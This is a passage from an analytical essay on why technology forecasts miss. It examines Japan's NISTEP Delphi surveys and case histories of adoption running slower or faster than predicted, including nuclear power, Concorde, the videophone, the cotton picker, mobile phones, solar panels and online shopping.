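The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the reasons forecasts fail depend on their topics. In the fifth survey, 73 per cent of the topics concerned understanding, development or practical use, and a forecast that engineers will develop something usually fails for engineering reasons. The first two surveys had more topics with a social side, and social problems and little need accounted for a larger share of the failed forecasts. A survey of only adoption forecasts might have produced a very different list of reasons.

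The categories also overlap. The experts were right that people would want to send data between almost all countries, but wrong that ISDN would carry it. This is similar to the mistake Muehlhauser described of not knowing which working technology would win in the market. Some topics combined several kinds of forecast. In 1992 the experts predicted that widespread screening and better public knowledge would raise average five-year survival for all cancers from 50 per cent to more than 70 per cent by 2003. This forecast covers both adoption and a measured effect on health, and the panels blamed its failure on technical difficulty, social problems and cost.

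### Separate dates for technology and society

In later surveys, NISTEP asked for two dates. Its reference slides *On Conducting the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2018) define them for the eleventh survey. "Technical realisation" meant that the topic had been achieved somewhere in the world, including Japan, and "social realisation" meant that it had then become a reality in Japanese society. So the gap between the two dates is an expert forecast of the adoption lag, although it includes any delay in bringing a foreign technology to Japan.

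The published examples have gaps of about a decade:

| Topic | Survey | Technical date | Social date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical quantum cryptography | Eighth (2005) | 2017 | 2027 |
| Highly secure quantum optical communication | Eighth (2005) | 2018 | 2028 |
| Drug that prevents cancer from spreading | Ninth (2010) | 2023 | 2032 |
| Cheap, large thin-film solar cells with at least 20% efficiency | Ninth (2010) | 2019 | 2027 |

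These experts distinguished a working technology from a widely used one, but it is less clear whether they allowed enough time between the two. Ten years is much shorter than the lag for factory electricity, but that lag was measured until electricity had half of the market, and "social realisation" can require much less adoption. For the cancer drug, it meant general clinical use.

The experts also seem to have been less settled about the social dates. Yokoo and Koshiba's *Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"* examined how answers changed in the second round of the tenth survey. The median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, typically to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, to around five years. Both kinds of change were more common for social dates than for technical ones, and for distant dates than for near ones.

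### Whether something happens, and when

One large gap in the 2009 assessment is that the panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because the actual years were often hard to determine. For example, in 1992 the experts forecast that by 2008 scientists would be able to insert foreign genes at any chosen place on a human chromosome. NISTEP's slides date the first of the main gene-editing methods to 1996 and the best known, CRISPR, to 2012, so the forecast was too late or too early depending on which method counts.

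The 70 per cent figure is therefore evidence about whether forecast developments happen at all, and it includes successes that arrived decades late. Delphi panels have a very uneven record on that question. Japan's experts did well if partial successes are counted, but poorly otherwise. The RAND panels did poorly, while the 1981 Delphi forecasts about mental health care did fairly well.

The evidence about timing is patchier and mixed. The best-known failures in the Japanese surveys are topics that the experts kept postponing. In 1977 they expected that a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to around 2000, then to 2002 or 2005, then to 2007 or 2011, and the ninth survey moved it to 2023. Over 33 years, the forecast date slipped by 30 years. The date for integrated traffic control in large cities slipped from 1983 in the first survey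 to 2003 in the fifth. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that they had been over-optimistic and that many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Other topics came true earlier than forecast. About twenty years after each of the first five surveys, assessors found that 20 to 30 per cent of the topics with forecast dates still in the future had already come true at least in part. The share varied widely by field. In the fifth survey, experts dated 46 life-science topics to 2010 or later, but panels judged that 29 of them had come true, fully or partly, by the end of 2009. A general rule that forecast dates are too early would therefore have misled people working in biology. In energy and in space, which also had many distant forecasts, only one or two topics came true early.

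A panel can miss a breakthrough that is about to happen. For the sixth survey, the experts forecast that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. They had just finished answering when, in February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which leaves out the few experts who see something coming. The first survey's date for a similar technique, 2000, was much closer, but Yokoo's Japanese article advises against taking it at face value. It was the last year the survey covered, and probably meant only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

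The same survey produced a good forecast about AI. The experts predicted that software would beat the reigning champion of professional shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by 2013. The program Ponanza did so in 2017. The forecast was off by four years in twenty, which would count as a success under the 30 per cent rule that Mullins used. Unlike most of the topics, this one described a single public event, so it is easy to tell whether and when it happened.

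Agreement among experts is a poor guide to the accuracy of their dates. When NISTEP worked with the Fraunhofer institute that ran Germany's survey, experts in the two countries disagreed about which topics were important but gave similar dates. They read much of the same research, so they could easily have shared the same mistakes. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, concluded that Japan's fifth survey would have been more reliable if only specialists had answered. Wise compared forecasts with outcomes and found that specialists had no advantage in their own fields. Kondo and Hiromatsu had hardly any outcomes to check, because they published only five years after the survey.

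Checks of this kind don't cover technologies that the organisers never asked about. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method could not reveal unexpected breakthroughs, and the choice of topics in Japan's surveys has followed fashion. *Trends in Forecasts of Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) counts the topics that mention AI in all twelve surveys. There were 13 in the fourth survey and 14 in the fifth, during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI. The number then fell to one in 2005 and none in 2010. Two years later, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. The twelfth survey, published in 2025, has 44 such topics.

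## Case histories: technologies that spread more slowly than forecast

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners, the videophone and the mechanical cotton picker all worked, but people adopted each of them much later, or in much smaller numbers, than somebody had predicted. Unlike hit rates for long lists of forecasts, the history of a single technology can explain how this happened for that technology.

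### Forecasts of nuclear capacity

An experimental American reactor first generated electricity in December 1951, and a full-scale power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached its design output six years later. Gielecki and Hewlett give these dates in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. By 1966, reactors made up about half of the new steam-driven capacity that American utilities were announcing, according to Resources' *Nuclear reactions*.

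In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The actual capacity was 98 gigawatts, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

Global forecasts missed by about as much. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave a main estimate of 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000 and a maximum of 5,300 GW. The world had 348 GW in 2000 (Moriarty 2021, *Global nuclear energy*) and only 377 GW at the end of 2024 (Foro Nuclear, *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*).

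The table compares these forecasts with others for the same year. Moriarty gives the figures from 1959 and 1976, and Goodman and Krymm give those from 1974. The 1975 American figure comes from ORNL (a government laboratory), the 1979 figure from GAO (the auditing office of the US Congress), and the 1980 figures from the IAEA.

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Area | Capacity expected in 2000 (GW) |
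|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Lane | United States | 600 |
| 1972 | AEC | United States | 825–1,500 |
| 1974 | AEC | United States | 850–1,400 |
| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration | United States | 625 (low case) |
| 1979 | GAO | United States | 340 |
| | *Actual* | United States | 98 |
| 1974 | AEC | World | 2,450–3,950 |
| 1975 | Goodman and Krymm | World | 3,600 (maximum 5,300) |
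| 1976 | IAEA | World | 2,500 |
| 1980 | IAEA | World | 1,030–1,650 |
| | *Actual* | World | 348 |

Forecasts for a nearer year, 1980, were less extreme. Goodman and Krymm list American forecasts of 40 GW made in 1962, 95 GW in 1966, 145 GW in 1967, 151 GW in 1971 and 102 GW in 1974. The EIA counts 52 GW in 1980. Oddly, the oldest forecast was the closest, and the 1971 forecast, made only nine years ahead, was nearly three times the actual figure.

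Forecasters had learned a lot about reactors in between, but much of it concerned orders rather than operating experience. An IAEA article of 1967, the year the forecast jumped to 145 GW, noted that none of the second generation of American reactors had begun routine operation. It added that nobody would soon repeat the very low price of Oyster Creek, the plant that had set off the wave of orders. Manufacturers had offered some early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, so the prices utilities saw were a poor guide to what a reactor cost.

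### Why utilities stopped building reactors

A large part of the error came from overestimating total demand for electricity. American power stations generated about 3,800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, and reactors supplied a fifth of that. If reactors ran at 70 per cent of full output on average, as Goodman and Krymm assumed, about 620 GW of nuclear capacity would have supplied the whole 3,800 billion. The AEC's lowest forecast for 2000 was a third more than the country could have used even with no other power stations.

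Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. Supplying half of actual American demand that year would have taken about 310 GW of nuclear capacity, but the AEC had forecast 825 GW. By this rough estimate, overestimated demand accounts for the difference between the two figures, and other causes kept two thirds of the remaining 310 GW from being built.

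Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, say forecasters overestimated demand because they extended past trends. The last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put the country's total energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 billion kilowatt-hours), but actual use was 103. The forecast was based on growth of 3.6 per cent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. In the 1960s an analyst named Starr projected that half of US energy would go into generating electricity by the end of the century, but the share in 2000 was 33 per cent. Together, the two forecasts implied that power stations would use about 100 exajoules in 2000, roughly three times the 34 or so they actually used.

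Power stations last for decades, so utilities build new ones mainly to meet growth. Gielecki and Hewlett report that American electricity demand grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9 per cent a year over the next two decades. Demand would have risen eightfold between 1974 and 2000 at the earlier rate, but only doubled at the later one. The slowdown removed most of the market for new stations of any kind, and utilities kept running the coal plants they already owned. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

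France helps to separate the effect of weak demand from the other causes, because its state utility did not abandon any reactor orders. In 1973 French planners forecast electricity consumption of 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, but the actual figure was 430 billion. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, blames the error for a lasting surplus of reactors. Demand fell short of forecasts in both France and the United States, but in France this led to overcapacity instead of cancelled plants.

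Nobody in 1972 could have predicted when the oil embargo would happen. But higher prices explain only part of the slowdown in the growth of energy use. In 1979 Hudson and Jorgenson forecast the oil and electricity prices of 2000 about right, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60 per cent because they didn't foresee how much more efficiently people would use energy. Some of the slowdown was also foreseeable from simple limits. Starr's percentage could not keep growing exponentially, because it could not exceed 100. In the 1970s California's energy commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity use would slow.

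Craig and colleagues argue that forecasters in this period also underestimated their own uncertainty. The AEC's ranges support this claim, since even its lowest figures for 2000 were more than eight times too high. One scenario, by the physicist Amory Lovins, came very close to actual energy use in 2000, but he meant it to show what was possible. It also had energy use falling at a time when it was rising, and it included no nuclear power.

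Cost was the other major obstacle. Gielecki and Hewlett compare estimated and final construction costs for 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost $623 per kilowatt, about twice the original estimate. Those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost $2,346, nearly four times the original estimate. Utilities had raised their estimates in the meantime, but costs rose faster. Final costs exceeded even the estimates made when plants were 90 per cent complete, by about 14 per cent on average.

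Many products follow a learning curve, a regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. Nuclear power did so only at first. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries, which had built 58 per cent of the world's reactors, fell fast until the late 1960s and 1970s and then rose fast. In the United States, manufacturers moved to large plants before they had much experience with small ones, and they designed most reactors individually, so they learned little from one project that they could use on the next.

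Forecasters also expected reactors to be far cheaper to run than fossil-fuel plants. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, and that the saving would repay a reactor's extra construction cost within three or four years. They wrote that everyone recognised cheap energy was gone for ever. But by 1992, American nuclear and fossil-fuel plants both cost a little under 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to run. Fossil-fuel plants had become much cheaper to run since 1985, and the average staff of a large nuclear plant had grown from 150 people in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990.

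New safety rules required much of that extra staff, especially after accidents at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979. Most of the fall in forecasts came before Three Mile Island, although people often blame that accident for the end of nuclear expansion. GAO's 1979 forecast of 340 GW deliberately left out any lasting effect of the accident and was already 60 per cent below the AEC's low case of 1974. By 1994 no American reactor ordered after 1973 had been finished. The effect of regulation is harder to separate from that of cost, because stricter rules were one reason costs rose.

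Goodman and Krymm knew about nearly all of these problems. In 1975 they listed licensing, public attitudes, high interest rates and the strain of building so many plants at once, and admitted they could not quantify several of them. Even so, they wrote of the "certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role", and their main estimate was ten times too high.

Promotion may partly explain why forecasts of nuclear power were too high. Craig and colleagues say that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) designed its 1962 forecast to sell reactors. In the letter that opens the AEC's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), its chairman told President Kennedy that it had not tried to assess how research might make rival energy sources cheaper. But academic economists who were not selling reactors made similar mistakes. Paul Joskow and Martin Baughman thought the United States would most likely have between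 400 and 600 GW of nuclear capacity by 1995. Moreover, the AEC's 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low.

Some later forecasters overcorrected. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the US government's international outlooks consistently underestimated nuclear power in 2000, even as late as 1999, because they did not account for longer plant lives and better performance. Longer-range projections have been too high. Böse, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) found in *The “Nuclear Energy Paradox”* that international organisations have repeatedly projected strong nuclear growth since the 1970s, often by assuming large cost reductions that didn't happen.

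### Supersonic airliners

Kay recalls in *The future is not what it used to be* that Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list included giant supersonic jets. They gave no number, but that same year the US Federal Aviation Administration, in its economic case for an American supersonic airliner, forecast a market of about 500 aircraft by 1990, even if governments banned supersonic flight over land.

Supersonic airliners worked almost at once. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, and the British-French Concorde followed two months later. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. But in 1990 the world's supersonic airline fleet was little more than a dozen Concordes, all flown by British Airways and Air France. Congress had stopped paying for the American design in 1971, and the Tu-144 had carried passengers for only about seven months.

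Concorde's main problem was its running cost. It carried about 100 people across the Atlantic on roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 used to carry nearly four times as many. This was already a problem before the oil shock made it worse. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, nine months before the embargo. Pan Am had ordered the 747 in 1966, so a forecaster in 1967 could see that airlines would soon have a much cheaper way to carry passengers. Kay remarks that the transatlantic service of 1999 was essentially the same as the jumbo-jet service of thirty years earlier, apart from better seats and friendlier attendants.

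Sonic booms ruled out routes over land. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 booms, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. It banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The forecast of 500 aircraft had allowed for such a restriction, so the ban cannot explain why airlines bought so few for ocean routes, where passengers would have had to pay for the aircraft's high fuel use.

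### The videophone

In 1927 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, sent live pictures of Herbert Hoover from Washington to New York during a telephone call. AT&T opened public videophone booths in three cities in 1964 and began a commercial service, Picturephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970. AT&T executives predicted that a million sets would be in use by 1980. The service never had more than a few hundred subscribers, and AT&T had nearly abandoned it by the end of the 1970s.

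Picturephone subscribers paid $160 a month for a set and half an hour of calls, when an ordinary telephone cost a few dollars. They also had almost nobody to call. A videophone becomes more useful as more people own one, so each potential customer had good reason to wait for others to buy first. One video call also took up about as much network capacity as a hundred voice calls, which kept prices high however cheaply AT&T could build the sets.

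AT&T could have known all of this by 1970. It set the price itself, its engineers knew how much capacity a picture needed, and few people had used the booths at $16 or more for three minutes. It is less clear that people didn't want to see each other when they called. Video calls became common once people had broadband, and later smartphones with cameras, which they had bought for other reasons. A 1970 survey asking people whether they would like a videophone might therefore have predicted use in the distant future reasonably well, but it would have been very misleading about use in 1980.

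### The mechanical cotton picker

In August 1936, the brothers John and Mack Rust demonstrated a cotton-picking machine in Mississippi that picked more in an hour than a worker could in a day. The Rusts were socialists and worried about their own invention. That year they warned that selling it without restriction would put 75 per cent of workers in the sharecropping regions out of work. They gave no date, so the timing of their forecast can't be checked, but they and many Southern newspapers clearly expected the machine to spread soon.

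Machines picked only about 8 per cent of American cotton in 1950, but half around 1960 and nearly all of it by about 1970. They took about 24 years after the Rusts' demonstration to reach half of the crop.

The delay was partly technical. The Rust machine broke down often, and International Harvester began large-scale production of a sturdier one only in the late 1940s. Cheap labour mattered at least as much. During the Depression, planters paid well under a dollar per hundred pounds of hand-picked cotton, and a machine had to pick it for less. Wages rose sharply during the Second World War as workers left for the army and factories. Farms in California, which paid higher wages and had larger, flatter fields, adopted the machine years before those in Mississippi.

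The picker also depended on other changes. Cotton gins needed equipment to dry and clean machine-picked cotton, which was damp and full of leaves. Farmers needed chemicals to strip the leaves from the plants before harvest, and varieties whose bolls ripened together and that grew to a convenient height. Above all, they needed a way to control weeds without hoeing. A planter who still needed dozens of families to hoe the fields in spring could also use them for the harvest, and so saved little by buying a picker. Effective weedkillers spread only in the 1950s. Planters also had to combine small plots, which tenants worked with mules, into large fields worked with tractors, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to benefit from electric motors.

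### Which causes forecasters could have known

| Cause | Where it slowed adoption | What people knew when they made the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost against rivals | Supersonic airliners, nuclear power | Concorde's heavy fuel use; not the later rise in reactor staffing |
| Missing complementary equipment | Videophone, cotton picker | The lack of network capacity and of any substitute for hoeing |
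| Weak demand | Nuclear power, videophone | The failure of the videophone booths; not the date of the slowdown in electricity use |
| Regulation and public opposition | Nuclear power, supersonic airliners | That both existed; not how far they would go |
| Cheap labour | Cotton picker | The wage for hand-picking; not when it would rise |
| Long-lived existing equipment | Nuclear power | That power stations last for decades |

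In most of these cases forecasters could see the obstacle in advance but could not know how large it was or how long it would last. Because the obstacles were visible, the failures look more avoidable than they were. The first telephone subscribers also had hardly anyone to call, and a sceptic in 1880 could have listed the telephone's obstacles correctly and still been wrong to predict that it would not spread.

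These four technologies are also famous because they disappointed people. They show how a particular obstacle can hold back a technology that works, and comparisons such as California with Mississippi give some evidence of which obstacle mattered. They can't show how often forecasters overestimate adoption or how common each cause is, because they were chosen for their slowness. The Japanese panels that recorded a reason for every unrealised topic came closer to measuring how common each cause was, although most of their topics concerned development or practical use. A better test would follow every technology that worked by some date, such as 1960, including those that nobody remembers as failures and those that spread faster than anyone had forecast.

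## Case histories: technologies that spread faster than forecast

Mobile phones, solar panels and online shops all spread far beyond what some prominent forecasters expected. Each already worked in some form at the time, so the forecasters' mistakes were about adoption. Forecasters also misjudged the adoption of supersonic airliners and videophones, but in those cases they overestimated it.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

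In the usual account, which appears in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey around 1980 how many Americans would have mobile phones in 2000. McKinsey forecast 900,000, and AT&T decided that the business wasn't worth pursuing. The actual number was about 109 million. The Economist's 1999 article "Cutting the Cord" instead gives 900,000 as the forecast for the whole world. So What?'s newsletter item *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* repeats that version, though its title is wrong to mention smartphones, which didn't exist in the early 1980s. None of the three sources names the McKinsey report that gave the figure.

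In an older account, from about 1994, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia don't mention McKinsey and say that AT&T's Bell Labs made the forecast for the United States a decade earlier. Craig McCaw, who ran a cable television company, came across the same figure in an AT&T document in 1981. There is fairly good evidence that AT&T had such a forecast, but the claim that McKinsey produced it rests on hearsay from nearly twenty years later. Both accounts could be true if AT&T's document used a number from its consultants.

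It is also unclear how McKinsey made the forecast. According to the later accounts, it cited heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and high prices. If so, it based its forecast of the market in 2000 on the products available in 1980.

The part about AT&T's withdrawal is doubtful. AT&T had been asking for radio frequencies for mobile phones since the 1940s. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* reports that in 1979 the company told Congress it would build 35 systems covering 70 cities. It lost the business in 1984, when the government broke up its telephone monopoly and the settlement gave cellular service to the new regional companies. The trade newspaper RCR Wireless says AT&T let its cellular holdings go because expectations were so modest. Low expectations may well have made the holdings easier to give up. In 1994 AT&T paid $11.5 billion for McCaw's company, which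 had bought up licences while they were cheap.

The figure of 900,000 was low even for its time. AT&T had run a trial in Chicago with 2,000 customers, and Davis reports that the usual estimate based on it put the potential market at 2 per cent of the population, or four to five million people. Early in 1984 Donald Porter, a marketing director, predicted more than two million subscribers by 2000, which seemed boastful then.

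Later forecasts were much closer, as the table shows. The 1993 projection and its outcome are from RCR Wireless. The 1995 forecast is from the consultancy EMCI, reported in RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*. It includes a newer kind of mobile service that used other frequencies. The figure for 2000 is from the Census Bureau, quoted in InternetNews' *Wireless broadband changing face of telecom* as nearly 110 million.

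| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Date forecast | US subscribers expected (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1981 | AT&T, perhaps from McKinsey | 2000 | 0.9 | 109 |
| 1984 | Porter | 2000 | Over 2 | 109 |
| 1993 | Industry projection | End of 1997 | 36 | 57 |
| 1995 | EMCI | 2000 | 80 | 109 |

Shorter horizons explain only part of the improvement. To match the actual number of subscribers, either of the first two forecasts would have needed about 28 per cent of extra growth in every year it covered, compared with 12 per cent for the 1993 projection and 6 per cent for EMCI's. Forecasters learned, but their numbers stayed too low for more than a decade. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that at the industry's tenth anniversary analysts joked about the old forecasts while issuing new ones that were also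 far too low.

In a survey of 27 new systems, the number of subscribers after six months was only 14 per cent above the original forecasts. By the late 1980s some forecasters expected at least 4 per cent of the population to subscribe within five years. They were about right, as the country had more than 13 million subscribers, or 5 per cent of the population, by late 1993. The very large errors came from forecasts made fifteen or twenty years ahead, before the service had any track record.

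### From the car phone to the pocket phone

Sheth and Sisodia report that the price of a handheld phone fell from about $4,000 in the mid-1980s to under $100 by 1994. Many customers paid nothing for the phone, because the network companies gave it away with a service contract and recovered the money from monthly bills. The average monthly bill also fell, from $197 in 1985 to about $70.

A company could also build its network in small steps, whereas a utility that ordered a nuclear reactor had to spend for years before it sold any power from it. A cellular system divides a city into cells, each with its own low-powered transmitter, so that several cells can use the same frequency at once. The first cells were about ten miles in radius. As customers arrived, the company could split these cells into smaller ones, down to a mile in radius, and reuse each frequency in more places. Later, digital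 transmission fitted three calls into the space of one, which cut the cost per user to about a third, according to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*.

Mobile phones also avoided the Picturephone's problem of having nobody to call, because the first mobile subscriber could reach every telephone in the country.

Perhaps the largest error was about what people would use the phones for. Engineers designed the early systems for cars, with a radio in the boot and a handset on the dashboard, and expected to sell them mainly to businesses. Business customers bought 71 per cent of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered them. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, observed in 1999 that mobile users now called a person rather than a place. A family needs only one telephone line for its house, but each member may want a mobile phone. The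 S-curve would therefore flatten at nearly the whole population rather than at some fraction of the country's vehicles.

Prepaid cards then brought in people who couldn't get or didn't want a contract, and text messages gave teenagers a cheap way to use a phone. In poor countries, where people could wait years for a fixed line, many got a mobile phone instead. Even enthusiasts underestimated how many subscribers this would add. Sheth and Sisodia thought the industry's expectation of well over 100 million subscribers worldwide by 1998 was conservative. By June 1999 the rich countries of the OECD alone had 293 million.

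All of this relied on capabilities that people had foreseen. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list mentioned two-way pocket phones as a possibility, and Motorola demonstrated a handheld cellular phone in 1973. Yet the FCC, which regulates American communications, wrote in 1995 that when it set the licensing rules in 1981 "no one predicted that the service would be as popular as it has become".

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

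The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its solar power projections are the best-documented series of adoption forecasts that turned out too low.

Energy Bulletin reports the projection from 2000, Pulse Ghana reports the one from early 2016, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports the one from 2018. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report the one from 2024 in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The outcomes are rounded and refer to the panels' rated output.

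| Projection made in | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW in total by 2020 |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW added each year | 75 GW added in 2016, 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 600 GW added in 2024, and more in 2025 |
| 2024 | Four times as much solar electricity by 2030 | Still open |

In 2009, the world passed the 18 GW of solar capacity projected for 2020. The IEA's 2018 projection looks worse, because it came after many years of rapid growth. Additions were then about 100 GW a year. In the agency's main scenario they shrank for the next seventeen years, but they grew sixfold within six years.

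*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Koomey, discusses a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the main scenario in each IEA outlook with actual solar installations. In each scenario, yearly installations stay near their level when the IEA made it. Actual installations kept rising, so each new outlook starts from a higher figure, but its projection is flat again.

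### How constant sales and learning curves interact

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 units this year. If it sells 10 every year, it will have sold 100 after ten years. If sales instead grow by 35 per cent a year, the total will pass 100 early in the sixth year and reach about 546 after ten. A forecast that assumed constant sales would therefore be 82 per cent too low.

Restarting the forecast from the latest figure each year doesn't help much, and it hides the problem. Next year's sales would be 13.5, so a forecast of 10 would be 26 per cent too low. The year after, sales would be 18.2 and the forecast 13.5, again 26 per cent too low. Someone who checked only the coming year's forecast would see a moderate, steady error, with no sign that the ten-year forecast was off by a factor of more than five.

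Constant sales also lead to the wrong price. The reason is the learning curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described for aeroplanes in 1936. Its formula is

C(x) = C(1) · x⁻ᵇ

where x is the number of units made so far, C(1) is the cost of the first and C(x) is the cost of the latest. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. For solar panels the learning rate has been about 20 per cent over the long run, which makes b about 0.32. In constant dollars, a panel cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents in 2019.

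With a 20 per cent learning rate, the cost falls much further when sales grow than when they stay constant. Under constant sales, cumulative sales rise from 10 at the end of the first year to 100 at the end of the tenth, which is 3.3 doublings and cuts the cost by about half. Under growing sales, they reach 546 after nearly 5.8 doublings, and the cost falls by 72 per cent. The gap widens in the second decade, when constant sales give only one more doubling and cut the remaining cost by 20 per cent, while continued growth gives more than four doublings and cuts it by over 60 per cent.

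A forecaster who assumes low sales will expect panels to stay expensive, and high prices are a reason to expect low sales. The two assumptions support each other, so the forecast looks consistent even when both are wrong.

The same loop made subsidies more effective than they first appeared. From 2000, a German law guaranteed solar panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years. This was a costly way to produce power in a cloudy country, but it paid for several early doublings. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the demand, and their cheaper panels then sold in countries that offered much less support.

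Learning curves show that costs fall as cumulative production rises, but they don't prove that production causes the fall. Lower prices also increase sales of solar panels, and research can lower costs without any sales. When production grows at a steady rate, it is hard to tell from the data whether costs are falling because manufacturers gain experience or because the technology improves over time. The difference may not matter much for a forecast, since both explanations predict similar costs as long as production keeps growing at that rate, but it does matter to a government deciding whether to subsidize early sales.

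### Scenarios that are not meant as predictions

The IEA reasonably replies to its critics that its main scenario follows from policies governments have adopted or announced, and that it doesn't present the scenario as a prediction. If governments later adopt stronger policies, outcomes will differ from the scenario even if the modelling was perfect. Many solar subsidies had caps or end dates, so a scenario based on them would level off.

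On this view, comparing the scenario with actual installations is unfair. It should be compared with what would have been installed if governments had kept their old policies, which nobody can observe.

However, besides policy, a modeller has to decide how fast panels will get cheaper and how many people will buy them without support, and the flat lines are hard to defend on these points. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports on a study of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated the growth of solar power. Those scenarios assumed much stronger policies, so weak stated policies cannot explain their error. They suggest that the IEA thought solar power would remain a costly choice, although they weren't predictions, and a modeller can meet a climate target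 with other technologies. pv magazine also reports that the study found the outlooks' projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

The IEA has also had to raise its projections for the next few years, which it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar by a quarter that year. The new figure for 2021 was nearly 40 per cent above the one it had published in May 2020, when it expected the pandemic to delay construction. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes a further increase in 2022. Part of that increase came from new policies, which governments adopted to replace Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine.

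It would be wrong to score each scenario as a failed prediction, but the reply is only a partial defense, because investors and officials often used the main scenario as a forecast, whatever the IEA called it. By 2024 the agency had changed its outlook and projected that solar power would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033.

### Online shopping and Clifford Stoll

In a February 1995 Newsweek article, "The Internet? Bah!", the astronomer Clifford Stoll dismissed the idea that people would shop online. Stoll had used computer networks for two decades and had become famous by catching a hacker. He gave no numbers or dates. He compared the promises made for the internet with the internet he knew, and pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

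One of his objections was that there was no trustworthy way to send money. Netscape was already building encryption into its web browser, which let customers send card numbers without exposing them to eavesdroppers. American law had also limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50 since the 1970s, so shoppers could buy from an unknown website without risking much. Fraud was still costly, but banks and sellers bore most of the losses.

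Stoll also thought that shopping needed salespeople. Online shops replaced much of what a salesperson does with search boxes, recommendations and customer reviews, though reviews, like salespeople, can be dishonest. Amazon, which opened in July 1995, published customer reviews from its early days.

The objection that people want to touch things before buying them was stronger. Amazon avoided it by starting with books, because new copies of the same book are identical. A website could also list far more titles than any shop had room for. Sellers of shoes and clothes later offered free returns so customers could try things on at home. Groceries took much longer to move online, and Webvan, a well-funded American online grocer, went bankrupt in 2001.

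Like the first mobile phone companies, these shops relied on systems that others had built. Customers reached them over telephone lines, paid by card and received their parcels by post, much as generative AI later reached people through the phones and browsers they already had. The shops also benefited from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling that a seller with no premises in a state didn't have to collect its sales tax. Amazon's investors accepted years of losses before the company made its first annual profit in 2003.

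Network effects also helped the internet spread. According to Quartz, the number of internet users grew from about 14 million in 1993 to 361 million in 2000, an average of nearly 60 per cent a year. Each new user gave shops more reason to open online, and the new shops gave other people a reason to get connected. On auction sites such as eBay, buyers and sellers attracted each other.

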